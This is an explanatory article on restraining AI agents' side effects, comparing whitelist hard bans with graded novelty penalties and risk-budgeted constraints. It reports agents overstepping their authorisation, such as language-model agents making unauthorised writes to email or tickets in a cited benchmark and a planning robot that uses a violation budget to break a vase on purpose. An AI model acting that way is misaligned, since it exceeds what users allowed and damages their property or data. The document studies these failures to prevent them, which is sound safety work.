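# Forbidding or charging for unlisted state changes in AI agents

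## What the choice is, and an example with numbers

An AI agent is a system that acts to reach a goal, such as a robot that carries parcels through a building or a program that answers its user's email. On the way to its goal, an agent could make changes its designer would never have agreed to. One way to restrain it is a whitelist, a list of the changes it may make without penalty. No list covers everything that can happen in a building or an inbox, so the designer must also decide how the agent treats unlisted changes. A hard ban removes every plan that contains an unlisted change, however high the plan's reward. A graded penalty keeps the plan available but lowers its reward, with a larger reduction for more unfamiliar or uncertain changes.

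### The agent as a planner

Both rules act on a choice among plans. That choice is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses one for a household robot. The process has a set of states S, each a full description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions A. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The process also has a starting state s₀ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

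A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value is the discounted reward the agent can expect from following it:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A planner is given T and r and searches for the policy with the highest value. If nothing is random, following a policy from s₀ produces a single sequence of events, usually called a plan. Each step from one state to the next is a state transition. For example, when the robot opens a door, the world changes from a state with the door shut to one with the door open. A whitelist either includes or omits this kind of transition.

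### The vase, and why designers list what is allowed

The standard example of a harmful change comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the path, and the robot knocks it over because going round would take longer. The fault is in r, not in the robot's learning or predictions. Two states that differ only in whether the vase is whole earn the same reward, so a route that saves a single step scores higher whatever it breaks. Amodei and colleagues class this among the problems that remain even with perfect learning and infinite data. The broken vase is a negative side effect, an undesired effect that comes on top of the intended one.

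*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the same conflict into a small grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. A box blocks the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down to a place from which it cannot be moved back. On a longer route, the agent pushes it sideways and could still return it. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 5 or 10 points for leaving the box stuck. Two deep reinforcement-learning agents trained on a suite of such worlds learned the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores, as one would expect of systems with no mechanism for handling the problem.

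A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a room holds many other things the agent could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that nobody may be able to identify them all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives examples of unforeseen harm from commercial products. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house, and another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The second hazard came to light only after the product reached Asia, because testing elsewhere had not accounted for people sleeping on the floor.

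So some designers list the acceptable changes instead. *Worrying about the Vase*, by the researcher Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2018), describes the idea as "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else". Leaving a change off this whitelist makes the agent miss an opportunity, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden changes allows harm. Computer security has long used the same default, giving a program no access to a file until someone grants it.

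The idea now applies to everyday software agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) sets 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specifies which writes (changes to stored data) the user has authorised for each. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted every task once. The agent made an unauthorised write in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a typical case, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Much of the total comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any write before a clarifying question counts as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%, which is much less alarming but still matters for an agent that handles someone's mail all day.

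### The two rules as formulas

Call the whitelist W, a set of permitted transitions. The hard ban is a constraint on the planner's search:

maximise V(π) over those plans π in which every transition the agent causes belongs to W

Zhang and colleagues give a working version that describes each state by its features (the position of each box, the cleanliness of each carpet) and sorts these into free, locked and unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked. The program requires exactly zero expected visits to any state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. Reward does not appear in this condition, so no amount of reward can loosen it.

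The graded penalty changes the quantity to maximise and leaves the set of plans alone. Each transition gets a novelty score n(s, s′), which is 0 for anything in W and grows with the distance from the changes that W lists or that the agent has seen before. N(π) is the sum of these scores along the plan, and the agent's problem becomes:

maximise V(π) − λ·N(π) over all plans π

The factor λ is the penalty scale, a non-negative number. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) studies penalties of the same form on an agent's overall impact, and notes that λ generally has to convert units as well as set the strictness. If reward is money and novelty is a distance between two kinds of change, λ is the price of one unit of that distance. This rule puts every change on the same scale as reward, which the ban never does.

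Neither formula contains a term for harm. An unlisted change is only one that is missing from W, and the designer may have left it off because it is dangerous or because it never came up. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road and stayed stopped because the birds would not move. Edging forward to startle the birds was harmless and useful, but it was missing from what the cars knew until someone added it. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work, which a penalty on impact would discourage. The benchmark figures above don't measure harm either, because *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures only whether the user authorised a write. If only writes visible outside the workspace count, the rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

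Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them and a disturbance tends to undo that. This is still a reason to be cautious about unlisted changes by default, but it gives a designer very little information about any particular change.

### Five plans for a delivery robot

The following example, with invented numbers, puts the two rules side by side. A robot has to bring a parcel to a room across a building. Delivery earns 10 and each minute on the way costs 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and every action has a certain outcome. The whitelist covers the robot's own movement along the corridors and the handing over of the parcel. The robot has five plans:

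| Plan | Net reward | Novelty score | Unlisted transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | none |
| Take the long way round | 2 | 0 | none |
| Open an unlisted door | 6 | 1 | the door opens |
| Shove a crate aside | 8 | 3 | the crate moves |
| Go through the vase | 9 | 8 | the vase breaks |

The long way takes eight minutes and nets 2. The door shortens the trip to four minutes, the crate to two and the vase to one. The reward column omits the vase because the designer, like the one in the original story, did not think of it. In the novelty column, opening the door is close to the listed changes and breaking the vase is far from them. We assume for now that these scores are correct, though nothing in the definition of novelty makes them track harm.

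The layout resembles the test problem of Zhang and colleagues, in which a robot must turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require moving a box that might hold something fragile, or opening a door that the user may not want open.

The hard ban rules out the plans involving the door, the crate and the vase. Of the two remaining plans, the robot picks the long way round, for a reward of 2. With no penalty (λ = 0), it picks the plan with the highest reward, which is going through the vase for 9. It chooses this over shoving the crate because it is one minute faster.

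A person looking at the table would probably choose the plan that leaves the door open instead. If nobody minds the open door, this plan is worth 4 more than the long way and breaks nothing. Whether a graded penalty makes the robot choose it depends on λ.

### What separates the rules

The rules differ in what they guarantee, how much useful work they prevent, and what happens when the novelty score is wrong.

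The ban gives a stronger guarantee than a graded penalty when the reward function is wrong. Suppose an error makes the vase plan worth 9,000 instead of 9. Under the ban, the robot still takes the long way round, because the constraint does not depend on reward. Under a graded penalty, a λ that kept the vase safe at 9 may be far too small at 9,000. This difference matters because mistaken rewards are the reason for having a safeguard. However, the ban covers only transitions that the agent predicts correctly, and it depends on the list being right.

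Keeping that promise means losing some work. In the table the loss is 4 units, the difference between the door and the long way. Without the long way, the loss is total, since the only plan left is to do nothing. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) describe a similar case, in which every path to the switch disturbs some object, so the robot has no plan it knows to be safe until it asks a person and learns, for instance, that the carpet may get dirty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested software agents and found that a policy of confirming before acting reduced unauthorised writes by 52–71% in three models, but also reduced the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points. TurnTrout says an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities, not unsafe behaviour. That is fair for a robot with a parcel but less fair for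 a car on a motorway, where, as Lindner and colleagues observe, doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

Errors in the novelty score affect the graded penalty but not the ban, which depends only on whether a transition is listed. Scoring the crate at 30 instead of 3 would not change what the ban forbids. But suppose the score measured the mass of whatever moved, and the light vase came out at 0.5. Going through the vase would then have a higher reward and a lower penalty than opening the door or shoving the crate, so no value of λ could make either alternative score better. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with the same defect. The penalty there counts the mass of waste, so the controller prefers a reaction with little waste, most of it toxic, to one with more waste that is harmless. Raising λ does not correct the preference, and a large enough λ shuts the plant down. A bad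 entry in the whitelist is worse because it undermines both rules. If the list allows objects on the floor to move, the robot can push the vase over without breaking the ban or incurring a penalty.

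## Forbidding every unlisted change

To enforce a hard ban, a designer has to express the whitelist in a form a planner can use. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2018 for a household robot whose user has given it a goal and an incomplete set of permissions. They assumed the permissions would stay incomplete because a user rarely has the time or foresight to specify them for everything in a house, and may wrongly expect the robot to know that a cat might escape through an open door.

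### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot knows that it may change some features of a state, the free ones, and must not change others, the locked ones. The remaining features are unknown, because nobody has told the robot whether it may change them. No feature is unknown to the user, who could say whether she minds a change to any given one. The method requires the robot's knowledge to match hers wherever it has any, so every feature the robot believes is free must really be free.

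The whitelist is therefore a list of features, and an unlisted transition is any step that changes a locked or unknown feature. The best plan under the ban, which the paper calls the safely-optimal policy, has the highest value among the policies that never reach a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

Forbidding every unlisted change is stricter than forbidding only lasting changes. It forbids a plan in which a robot opens an unknown door, walks through and shuts it again, because the door is open for part of the plan.

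### The linear program

Zhang and colleagues find the safely-optimal policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. The variables here are occupancy measures. The occupancy x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the robot is in state s and takes action a there. The program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), summed over all states and actions, subject to

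1. Σ x(s′, a′) over all actions a′ = γ·Σ x(s, a)·T(s′ | s, a) over all s and a, + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′
2. x(s, a) = 0 for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed

The objective equals the policy's value V(π), because the number of visits times the reward per visit adds up to the total reward. Constraint 1, the flow constraint, makes the visits to a state equal the arrivals there, plus one if it is the starting state (δ is 1 for the start and 0 elsewhere). Without this constraint, the solution could include endless visits to rewarding states that the robot cannot reach.

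Constraint 2 imposes the ban by setting the visits to forbidden states to zero. The flow constraint then rules out any action that could lead to one. In the earlier delivery robot example, suppose γ = 1 and the door always opens when the robot tries it. The visits to the state with the door newly open equal x(s₀, open the door) × 1. The ban makes them 0, so x(s₀, open the door) must be 0 and the robot never tries the door. An action that opened the door one time in a hundred would be ruled out for the same reason, so the ban is severe when actions have random outcomes.

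The solution converts back into a policy in which the robot, in state s, takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the 2020 follow-up by the same researchers, uses this approach instead of the more usual dynamic programming because extra constraints are easy to add to a linear program.

### What the guarantee rests on

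If the program has a solution, the resulting policy changes no locked or unknown feature, and no other policy with that property earns more reward. This guarantee applies to the robot's model of the house, so the model must be complete, including what every action does in every state, and the robot's beliefs about which features are free must be correct.

The 2020 paper also assumes that features keep their values unless the robot changes them. If a visitor opens an unknown door, that assumption fails, and every state is forbidden until someone shuts the door, even though the robot did nothing. The program then has either no solution or only solutions in which the robot keeps the visitor away from the door.

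The assumption most likely to fail in a real house is that the features cover everything that matters. If nobody wrote a vase into the model, the vase is absent from the state altogether, which is different from being an unknown feature in the paper's sense. A plan that breaks it changes no feature and so counts as safe. A gap in the feature list therefore allows harm, just as a gap in a list of forbidden changes does. TurnTrout's point that a gap in a whitelist leads only to missed opportunities applies only to missing permissions.

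Even when all the assumptions hold, the ban can leave the user without any permitted plan. In the switch problem mentioned earlier, the robot starts in the bottom left corner with door 1 open, doors 2 and 3 shut, a clean carpet and three boxes. The quickest route to the switch dirties the carpet. The other routes go through door 1 and then door 2, which the robot has to open. Along the way, it can push box 1 or box 2 aside, or take longer and walk around all the boxes. If the robot knows only that it may move about and flip the switch, each of these plans changes something it doesn't know it may change, so the linear program has no solution.

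The ban can also force the robot to use a needlessly slow plan. Suppose the user has said that the robot may open door 2 but must keep the carpet clean. The robot can now reach the switch, but only by the slowest of the four routes. If the boxes hold old newspapers, walking round them is unnecessary. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) similarly criticizes agents that avoid unfamiliar states because they are unsure of their objective. These agents avoid beneficial new states as well as harmful ones.

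### Which features are worth a question

The obvious remedy is to ask the user. Zhang and colleagues have the robot work out which answers could matter, because they say asking about every unknown feature "would be unbearably tedious".

To do this, the robot plans for hypothetical answers. A policy is dominating if it would be safely optimal under at least one way of sorting the unknown features into free and locked. A feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. The robot doesn't need to ask about the other features, because no set of answers would lead it to change them.

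The layout has three boxes, three doors and a carpet, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to sort them. The paper's algorithm avoids most of these by starting with nothing locked and then locking only features that an earlier plan has changed. It solves five planning problems:

| Locked for this trial | Best remaining route | Unknown features the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
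| Carpet | Push box 1 aside, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Push box 2 aside, open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | – |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Walk round the boxes, open door 2 | Door 2 |

The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and the algorithm skips the other 11. For example, locking box 2 along with the carpet changes nothing, because the best route with the carpet locked already leaves box 2 in place. Box 3 and door 3 never appear in the right-hand column, so the robot never asks about them. It also makes sense to ask about door 2 before the boxes, because pushing a box aside doesn't help if the door has to stay shut.

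In the worst case, the number of planning problems still doubles with each relevant feature, but Zhang and colleagues describe two layouts with n carpets in which n + 1 policies are enough.

### Choosing the question with the smallest worst-case regret

Suppose the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, with a question about k features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. Write q for the set of features in the question, and c for the set that the user would really allow the robot to change. After the answer, the robot may change the features in both sets, and u(q, c) is the value of its best safe plan. The regret of asking q is what the robot loses by not having asked the best alternative q′. The robot picks the q for which this loss is smallest in the worst case:

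choose q to minimise the largest value of u(q′, c) − u(q, c) over all q′ and c

Suppose the layout also has a long corridor that the robot can take without changing anything. Crossing the carpet is worth 10, the route past box 1 is worth 8, the route past box 2 is worth 7, walking round the boxes is worth 5, and taking the corridor is worth 2. The robot may ask about two features.

If the robot asks about the carpet and door 2, the worst case is a user who would allow changes to door 2 and box 1 but not the carpet. The robot learns that it may open door 2, and earns a reward of 5. Asking about box 1 and door 2 would have earned it 8, so the regret is 3. If the robot asks about box 1 and door 2 instead, the worst case is a user who minds every change except a dirty carpet. The robot then takes the corridor and earns 2 when it could have earned 10, so the regret is 8. Any other pair without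 the carpet also risks a regret of 8. Asking about the carpet and either box risks a regret of 6, because permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and door 2.

Whatever it asks, the robot changes only what the user has allowed. A poor question costs reward and leaves the ban intact.

Comparing every possible question becomes slow as k grows, so the paper adds two shortcuts. The robot starts from one question, finds the plan that would make it regret that question most, and adds to a pool of candidates every feature the plan changes. When the pool stops growing, it provably contains all the features of a best question. The robot also skips any question that it can tell is no better than one it has already evaluated. In one of the layouts with n carpets, the robot needs to consider only three carpets to find the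 best pair, however large n is. In the other layout, the shortcuts don't help, and the robot evaluates every pair.

A greedy method that adds features one at a time is faster but can choose badly. In the slides for the paper, Zhang and colleagues show a case with three carpets in which asking about one pair has a worst-case regret of 10, while asking about another has a worst-case regret of 1.

### The experiment with ten carpets

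Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 by 6 grid. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, moves up, right or diagonally, and has to reach a switch in the top right. Ten clean carpets lie on random cells, and each is an unknown feature. Crossing a carpet carries no penalty, while crossing a bare cell carries a random penalty of up to 1, so the robot scores better by dirtying the carpets. The left column and top row never have carpets, which guarantees one safe path. The researchers ran 1,500 trials, each with new carpet positions.

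They normalised the worst-case regret so that the best possible question scores 0 and a question that reveals nothing scores 1. Their algorithm always scored 0, matching a brute-force search. The proof guaranteed this, so the more informative results are the algorithm's speed and its lead over the alternatives. Brute force slowed down sharply as k grew. The greedy method often found the best question when k was small, but did worse with larger k. As k approached ten, every method did well because a question about nearly every feature leaves out very little. The algorithm's advantage was largest for questions about four features when all ten carpets were relevant.

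It is hard to tell from this result how useful the questions would be in a real house. Nobody answered them, and the score compares questions with each other but doesn't measure how much reward the best one adds. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with a simulated user who allows each change with probability p. It still beat the greedy method, except when p was close to 0 or 1.

They also sketch a finer kind of permission that lets the robot open a door if it shuts it again before the task ends. The greedy method then uses both of its questions to ask whether door 2 is locked and whether it is revertible. The minimax method asks about door 2 and the carpet. Shutting the door takes only one extra step, so the method gains little from knowing whether the door could stay open.

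### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method improves an existing safe plan, so it cannot help a robot that has none. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* addresses that case. It adds a constraint to the linear program requiring the robot to visit the goal states at least a set amount, because otherwise standing still would count as a safe policy. The robot then asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can prove that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. It chooses its questions to keep the average number as low as possible, given a probability for each feature that the user would call it free.

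The paper illustrates the approach with two paths to a switch. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3, so no safe plan exists if feature 1 is locked or if features 2 and 3 both are. The robot keeps two lists. The first contains the paths, and the robot crosses off a path when it learns that a feature it changes is locked. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block every path if locked, here {1} and {2, 3}. The robot crosses off a set when it learns that one of its features is free to change. The robot has proved that no safe plan exists once every path is crossed off, and it has a safe plan once every blocking set is crossed off.

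A simple rule is to ask about the feature whose answer would, on average, cross off the largest share of both lists. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.6. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, while checking the most promising path first takes 2.24.

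The rule does worse when a safe plan is very unlikely. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the rule still starts with a question about feature 1 and needs about 2.71 questions. A second rule, which also takes into account how likely each outcome is, starts with feature 2 and needs about 2.09.

The researchers tested both rules on 6 by 6 grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both rules came close to the optimal number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, while the rules needed much less computation. On a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, the full checklists required too much computation to complete, so the robot built them for five seconds and chose its question from the partial checklists. The second rule again came closest to the ideal, which was now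 a questioner who knew the answers in advance. Because an incomplete checklist could give the robot the wrong answer about whether a plan was safe, the robot used the linear program to check for a safe plan instead.

### Turner's objections

In 2018, Alexander Turner compared the ban with his own whitelisting method, which penalizes unlisted changes. He granted that the ban, unlike his penalty, guarantees that the agent obeys the whitelist, but he objected to the drawbacks of that guarantee.

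A robot under the ban would do anything it is allowed to do to avoid an unknown effect. It would walk for an hour to avoid moving a box by an inch, whatever the consequences of the delay. Because it can change only free features, its detours are fairly harmless while it is the only thing that moves. But with other people in the house, it could also stand in a doorway, as in the case of the visitor.

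Turner also objects that the ban leaves the robot unable to act when no perfect outcome is attainable. The 2020 paper partly answers this, since the robot can ask for permission and report failure if permission isn't given. That is good enough for a switch, but it doesn't help when every option, including waiting, changes something the user cares about.

His most damaging objection is that someone has to list the features. He asks how a robot outside a toy problem would decide whether a door counts as open if it is unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar. The number of features and values also grows very quickly as the surroundings become more complex. Zhang and colleagues don't require the user to rule on every feature, but they take the features as given, and the 2020 paper also assumes that the user understands them. Turner's method has a similar problem because it has to divide the world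 into objects and keep track of which is which. This is less demanding than listing every feature, but still hard for a robot in a cluttered room.

Zhang and colleagues have a better answer to the worry about how much computation this takes. A robot can simplify the problem in ways that err towards safety. It can assume that it must always shut a door again, even if the user would sometimes let it stay open. If it knows that the same permission applies to all the boxes, it can ask about one of them. It can also search for only some of the dominating policies. These shortcuts affect which question the robot asks. A worse question only makes the answer less likely to help, but safety depends on how the robot finds the policy it carries out.

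That last step still needs a method that enforces the ban exactly, even if its solution is otherwise approximate. According to the paper, the linear program can be intractable for large problems, and approximate planners may lose the guarantee. Ten carpets that are either clean or dirty already give 1,024 combinations for each position of the robot. The ban reduces the number of states, because a planner can delete every state in which a locked feature has changed. The problem therefore grows with each permission the robot is given.

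### Attempts to scale the method

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, ran the 2018 query method on five kinds of grid world, from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 cells, with all features unknown and questions about two features at a time. It solved none of them within 30 minutes per problem. It spent nearly all that time computing dominating policies, whose number grew exponentially. The result is consistent with the method's earlier success on a 6 by 6 grid, where only ten carpets could be relevant, but it shows that the method can handle little more than that.

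The paper's own method keeps the zero-visit constraint and drops the dominating policies. It starts with the user's reward function and a model of how the user thinks the robot's world works. The robot infers that the user accepts any state that an optimal plan in this model would visit, and it treats all other states as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a plan that reaches the goals in its actual environment without visiting any possibly forbidden state. If there is none, a linear program finds the plan that visits those states least, and the robot asks the user about the ones on that plan. It then bans the states that the user confirms as forbidden.

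On average, the method took between 1.4 and 14.25 questions per problem and under four minutes, even on the largest grids (12 by 12). A planner that instead gave suspect states a negative reward, without asking the user questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. The two planners differed in both the constraint and the questions, so the comparison is weak evidence that bans work better than penalties. The method also needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs, which the researchers supplied, and all the grids were tiny.

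*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) scales further by learning the constraint. A model trained on examples of side effects predicts whether a whole course of events is undesirable, and the planner maximises reward subject to that prediction. The method handles continuous worlds and effects that depend on the order of events. However, it may allow a change that resembles none of its training examples, whereas the original rule keeps an unknown feature locked until somebody frees it.

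*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the need for a complete model. It studies an agent that starts with no knowledge of a world with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are irreparable. Without help, the agent cannot tell whether an untried action could lead to lasting high reward or lasting disaster. At any step, it can ask a mentor what the mentor would do. It asks when its situation is unlike those it has seen before, and assumes that what it has learned carries over between similar states.

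The agent's average loss per step, compared with the mentor, provably goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks. Unlike the ban, this guarantee limits only the expected loss over a long run, so a forbidden change can still happen on any particular step. The bound on average loss also shrinks very slowly when states take many numbers to describe. With n such numbers, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). For n = 10, halving the bound on average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

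## What a ban means when outcomes are uncertain

As the previous section showed, the zero-visit constraint rules out any action with even a small chance of causing an unlisted transition. Outside a grid world, nearly every action carries some such chance. A robot moving down an empty corridor may clip a picture frame, and even a parked robot may trip somebody carrying glasses. If every action, including waiting, carries some risk, no action satisfies the constraint and the linear program has no solution. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) face this problem with self-driving vehicles in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*. Uncertainty about the vehicle and the traffic can be unbounded, so no planner can guarantee that the vehicle will avoid every collision.

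A usable ban therefore has to allow a small risk of violation. The designer can limit the probability of a violation for each action or for the whole plan, or limit the expected number of violations.

### A limit on each action

The simplest fix is to permit an action only if its own chance of causing an unlisted transition is at most a threshold ε. The designer can remove all other actions before planning starts, so the rule works with any planner, and the robot doesn't need to track the risks it has already taken.

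Small risks add up over a long plan. If each action independently has a 1% chance of causing an unlisted transition, a plan of n actions has a 0.99ⁿ chance of causing none. For 100 actions, that is about 37%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

| Actions at 1% each | Chance of at least one violation | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.69 |
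| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |

Every action in the table is within a 1% risk limit. The same limit forbids a single action that would finish the job at once with a 2% risk, so it can make the robot switch from a fairly safe plan to a much more dangerous one.

The 63% figure assumes that violations are independent. If a single hidden fault, such as a loose wheel, causes all of them, they occur together, and the chance of at least one violation could be as low as 1%. If no two violations can happen in the same run, the chance over 100 actions is 100%.

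### A limit on the whole plan

A chance constraint applies the limit to the plan:

P(the plan contains at least one unlisted transition) ≤ Δ

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) defines a version of this for failure at any step of the planning horizon, and calls Δ the risk budget. With Δ at 1%, the plan with 100 actions exceeds the budget. To meet it, the plan would need an average risk of about 0.01% per action, though the planner can divide the risk unevenly. One action might use 0.9% while the other 99 share the remaining 0.1%. The plan's overall risk stays within 1% even if the separate risks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the separate chances (Boole's inequality).

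Planning becomes harder because the best action now depends on what has already happened. For the constraint above, adding a flag to the state to record whether a violation has occurred is enough. The planner then counts only the transition that sets the flag, and the problem can again be solved as a linear program, with twice as many states. But once the flag is set, further violations make no difference to the constraint, so it gives a robot that has broken one vase no reason to avoid breaking another.

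*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies a more general limit, under which the total discounted charge for violations must stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. A designer could use it to allow minor violations but make a large total unlikely. The planner has to track how much of d remains. It works backwards through a table of states, remaining budgets and times to find the probability of overspending. Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each charge up, so that rounding errors make the robot more cautious.

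Any of these limits requires knowing how likely each outcome is, whereas the original ban required knowing only which outcomes were possible. Lu and Yi's agent estimates the probabilities from samples and assumes the worst ones consistent with its data. If no policy passes the safety test, it returns none. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which a good policy stays under the limit, and Lu and Yi prove that no learner can avoid this growth. Very low limits also take many trials to verify. To be 95% confident that an action causes a violation less than once in 10,000 attempts, a designer needs about 30,000 attempts without a violation.

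### A limit on the expected number

A constrained Markov decision process limits an average instead. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others below set limits. For the robot, write p(s, a) for the chance that action a in state s causes an unlisted transition. The linear program from the previous section then keeps its objective and flow constraint, but replaces the zero-visit constraint with:

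Σ x(s, a)·p(s, a) ≤ β, summed over all states and actions

This is still linear, so it is no harder to solve than before. But an average can hide rare disasters, as Lu and Yi point out. A plan that breaks one vase in every run has the same expected number of breakages as one that breaks 100 vases in 1% of runs.

When each violation counts as one, a limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of a violation, although *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) also objects that limits on expected costs cannot guarantee this. The chance of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number, so a β of 0.01 keeps that chance at or below 1%. Discounting weakens this guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a violation.

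The robot may also violate the whitelist on purpose. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that these problems have an optimal policy that may choose some actions at random. For the delivery robot from the first section, the door, crate and vase plans each contain one unlisted transition that is certain to happen. With β = 0.01, the best policy takes the long way in 99% of deliveries and goes through the vase in the other 1%, for an average reward of 2.07. It chooses the vase over the door because the vase plan earns more and both count as one violation. The designer meant to tolerate accidents, but the robot uses that tolerance to break the vase deliberately. A separate 1% limit on each action would prevent this, as would requiring a policy that never randomises.

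*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* shows how a tighter budget for contact can raise travel cost. In this 2026 navigation experiment, the researchers set the contact probability in a picking zone to 0.16. Without a constraint, the contact rate was 0.307. As the budget fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the contact rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the average travel cost rose by about half, from 22.41 to 33.99. At intermediate budgets, the average met the limit, but individual instances could exceed it. At budgets of 0.20 and 0.10, mixing routes gave an expected cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy within the budget.

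### How long is a plan?

A budget for the whole plan fixes the aggregation problem only within that plan. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day with a 1% budget for each can cause 73 violations a year. If the 1% has to cover the whole year, each delivery gets about 0.00014%, so the robot may hardly be able to leave its charging station.

Huang and colleagues make this choice explicit with an interval risk bound, which limits the probability of a collision over T steps to ρ₀ + δT. The fixed part, ρ₀, suits a task with a clear end. For a system that keeps running, δ sets how much the limit rises with each step. A designer who wants a collision probability of at most p per million steps sets ρ₀ to 0 and δ to p/1,000,000.

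Replanning can also cause a vehicle to exceed its budget. A vehicle usually plans a short distance ahead, takes the first step and plans again. Suppose it has a total budget of 1% for 1,000 steps, looks 20 steps ahead, and gives each short plan a proportional share of 0.02%. The planner may put the whole 0.02% into the first step, take that step, and receive another 0.02% for its next plan. Over 1,000 steps the total can reach 20%, or 20 times the budget. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, with the total exceeding the budget by a factor equal to the number of steps in each short plan.

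Their solution is a risk budget that starts at ρ₀ and grows by δ at each step. When the vehicle acts, it subtracts the risk of a collision at the next step and the risk of a collision during an emergency stop from there. It may choose only actions that leave enough budget for that stop, and it brakes when no plan fits the budget. In two simulated driving experiments, the method was safer and less cautious than strong alternatives. The researchers also ran it on a real truck.

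The guarantee depends on counting a stationary vehicle as safe, even if something hits it. A household robot may have no equivalent safe state. If waiting can also cause an unlisted transition and the budget has run out, the robot again has no permitted action.

### Jackson and Smith's argument about absolute prohibitions

Moral philosophers have studied the same difficulty. Absolutist theories forbid certain kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, however much good would come of them. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that these theories cannot cope with uncertainty. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, presents their example of two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche. Each avalanche will kill a different group of ten people unless a sniper shoots the skier responsible. The theory in question says that the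 sniper ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save others but must never kill an innocent person, and the sniper isn't sure whether either skier knows about the danger. The argument runs as follows, with numbers added:

1. The theory needs a rule for acts that might be of the forbidden kind. If any chance at all is too much, almost every act is forbidden. If only certainty counts, the prohibition almost never applies. This leaves a threshold, say 10%.
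2. Each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The sniper therefore ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second.
3. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both.
4. The chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. This is above the threshold, so the sniper ought not to shoot both.

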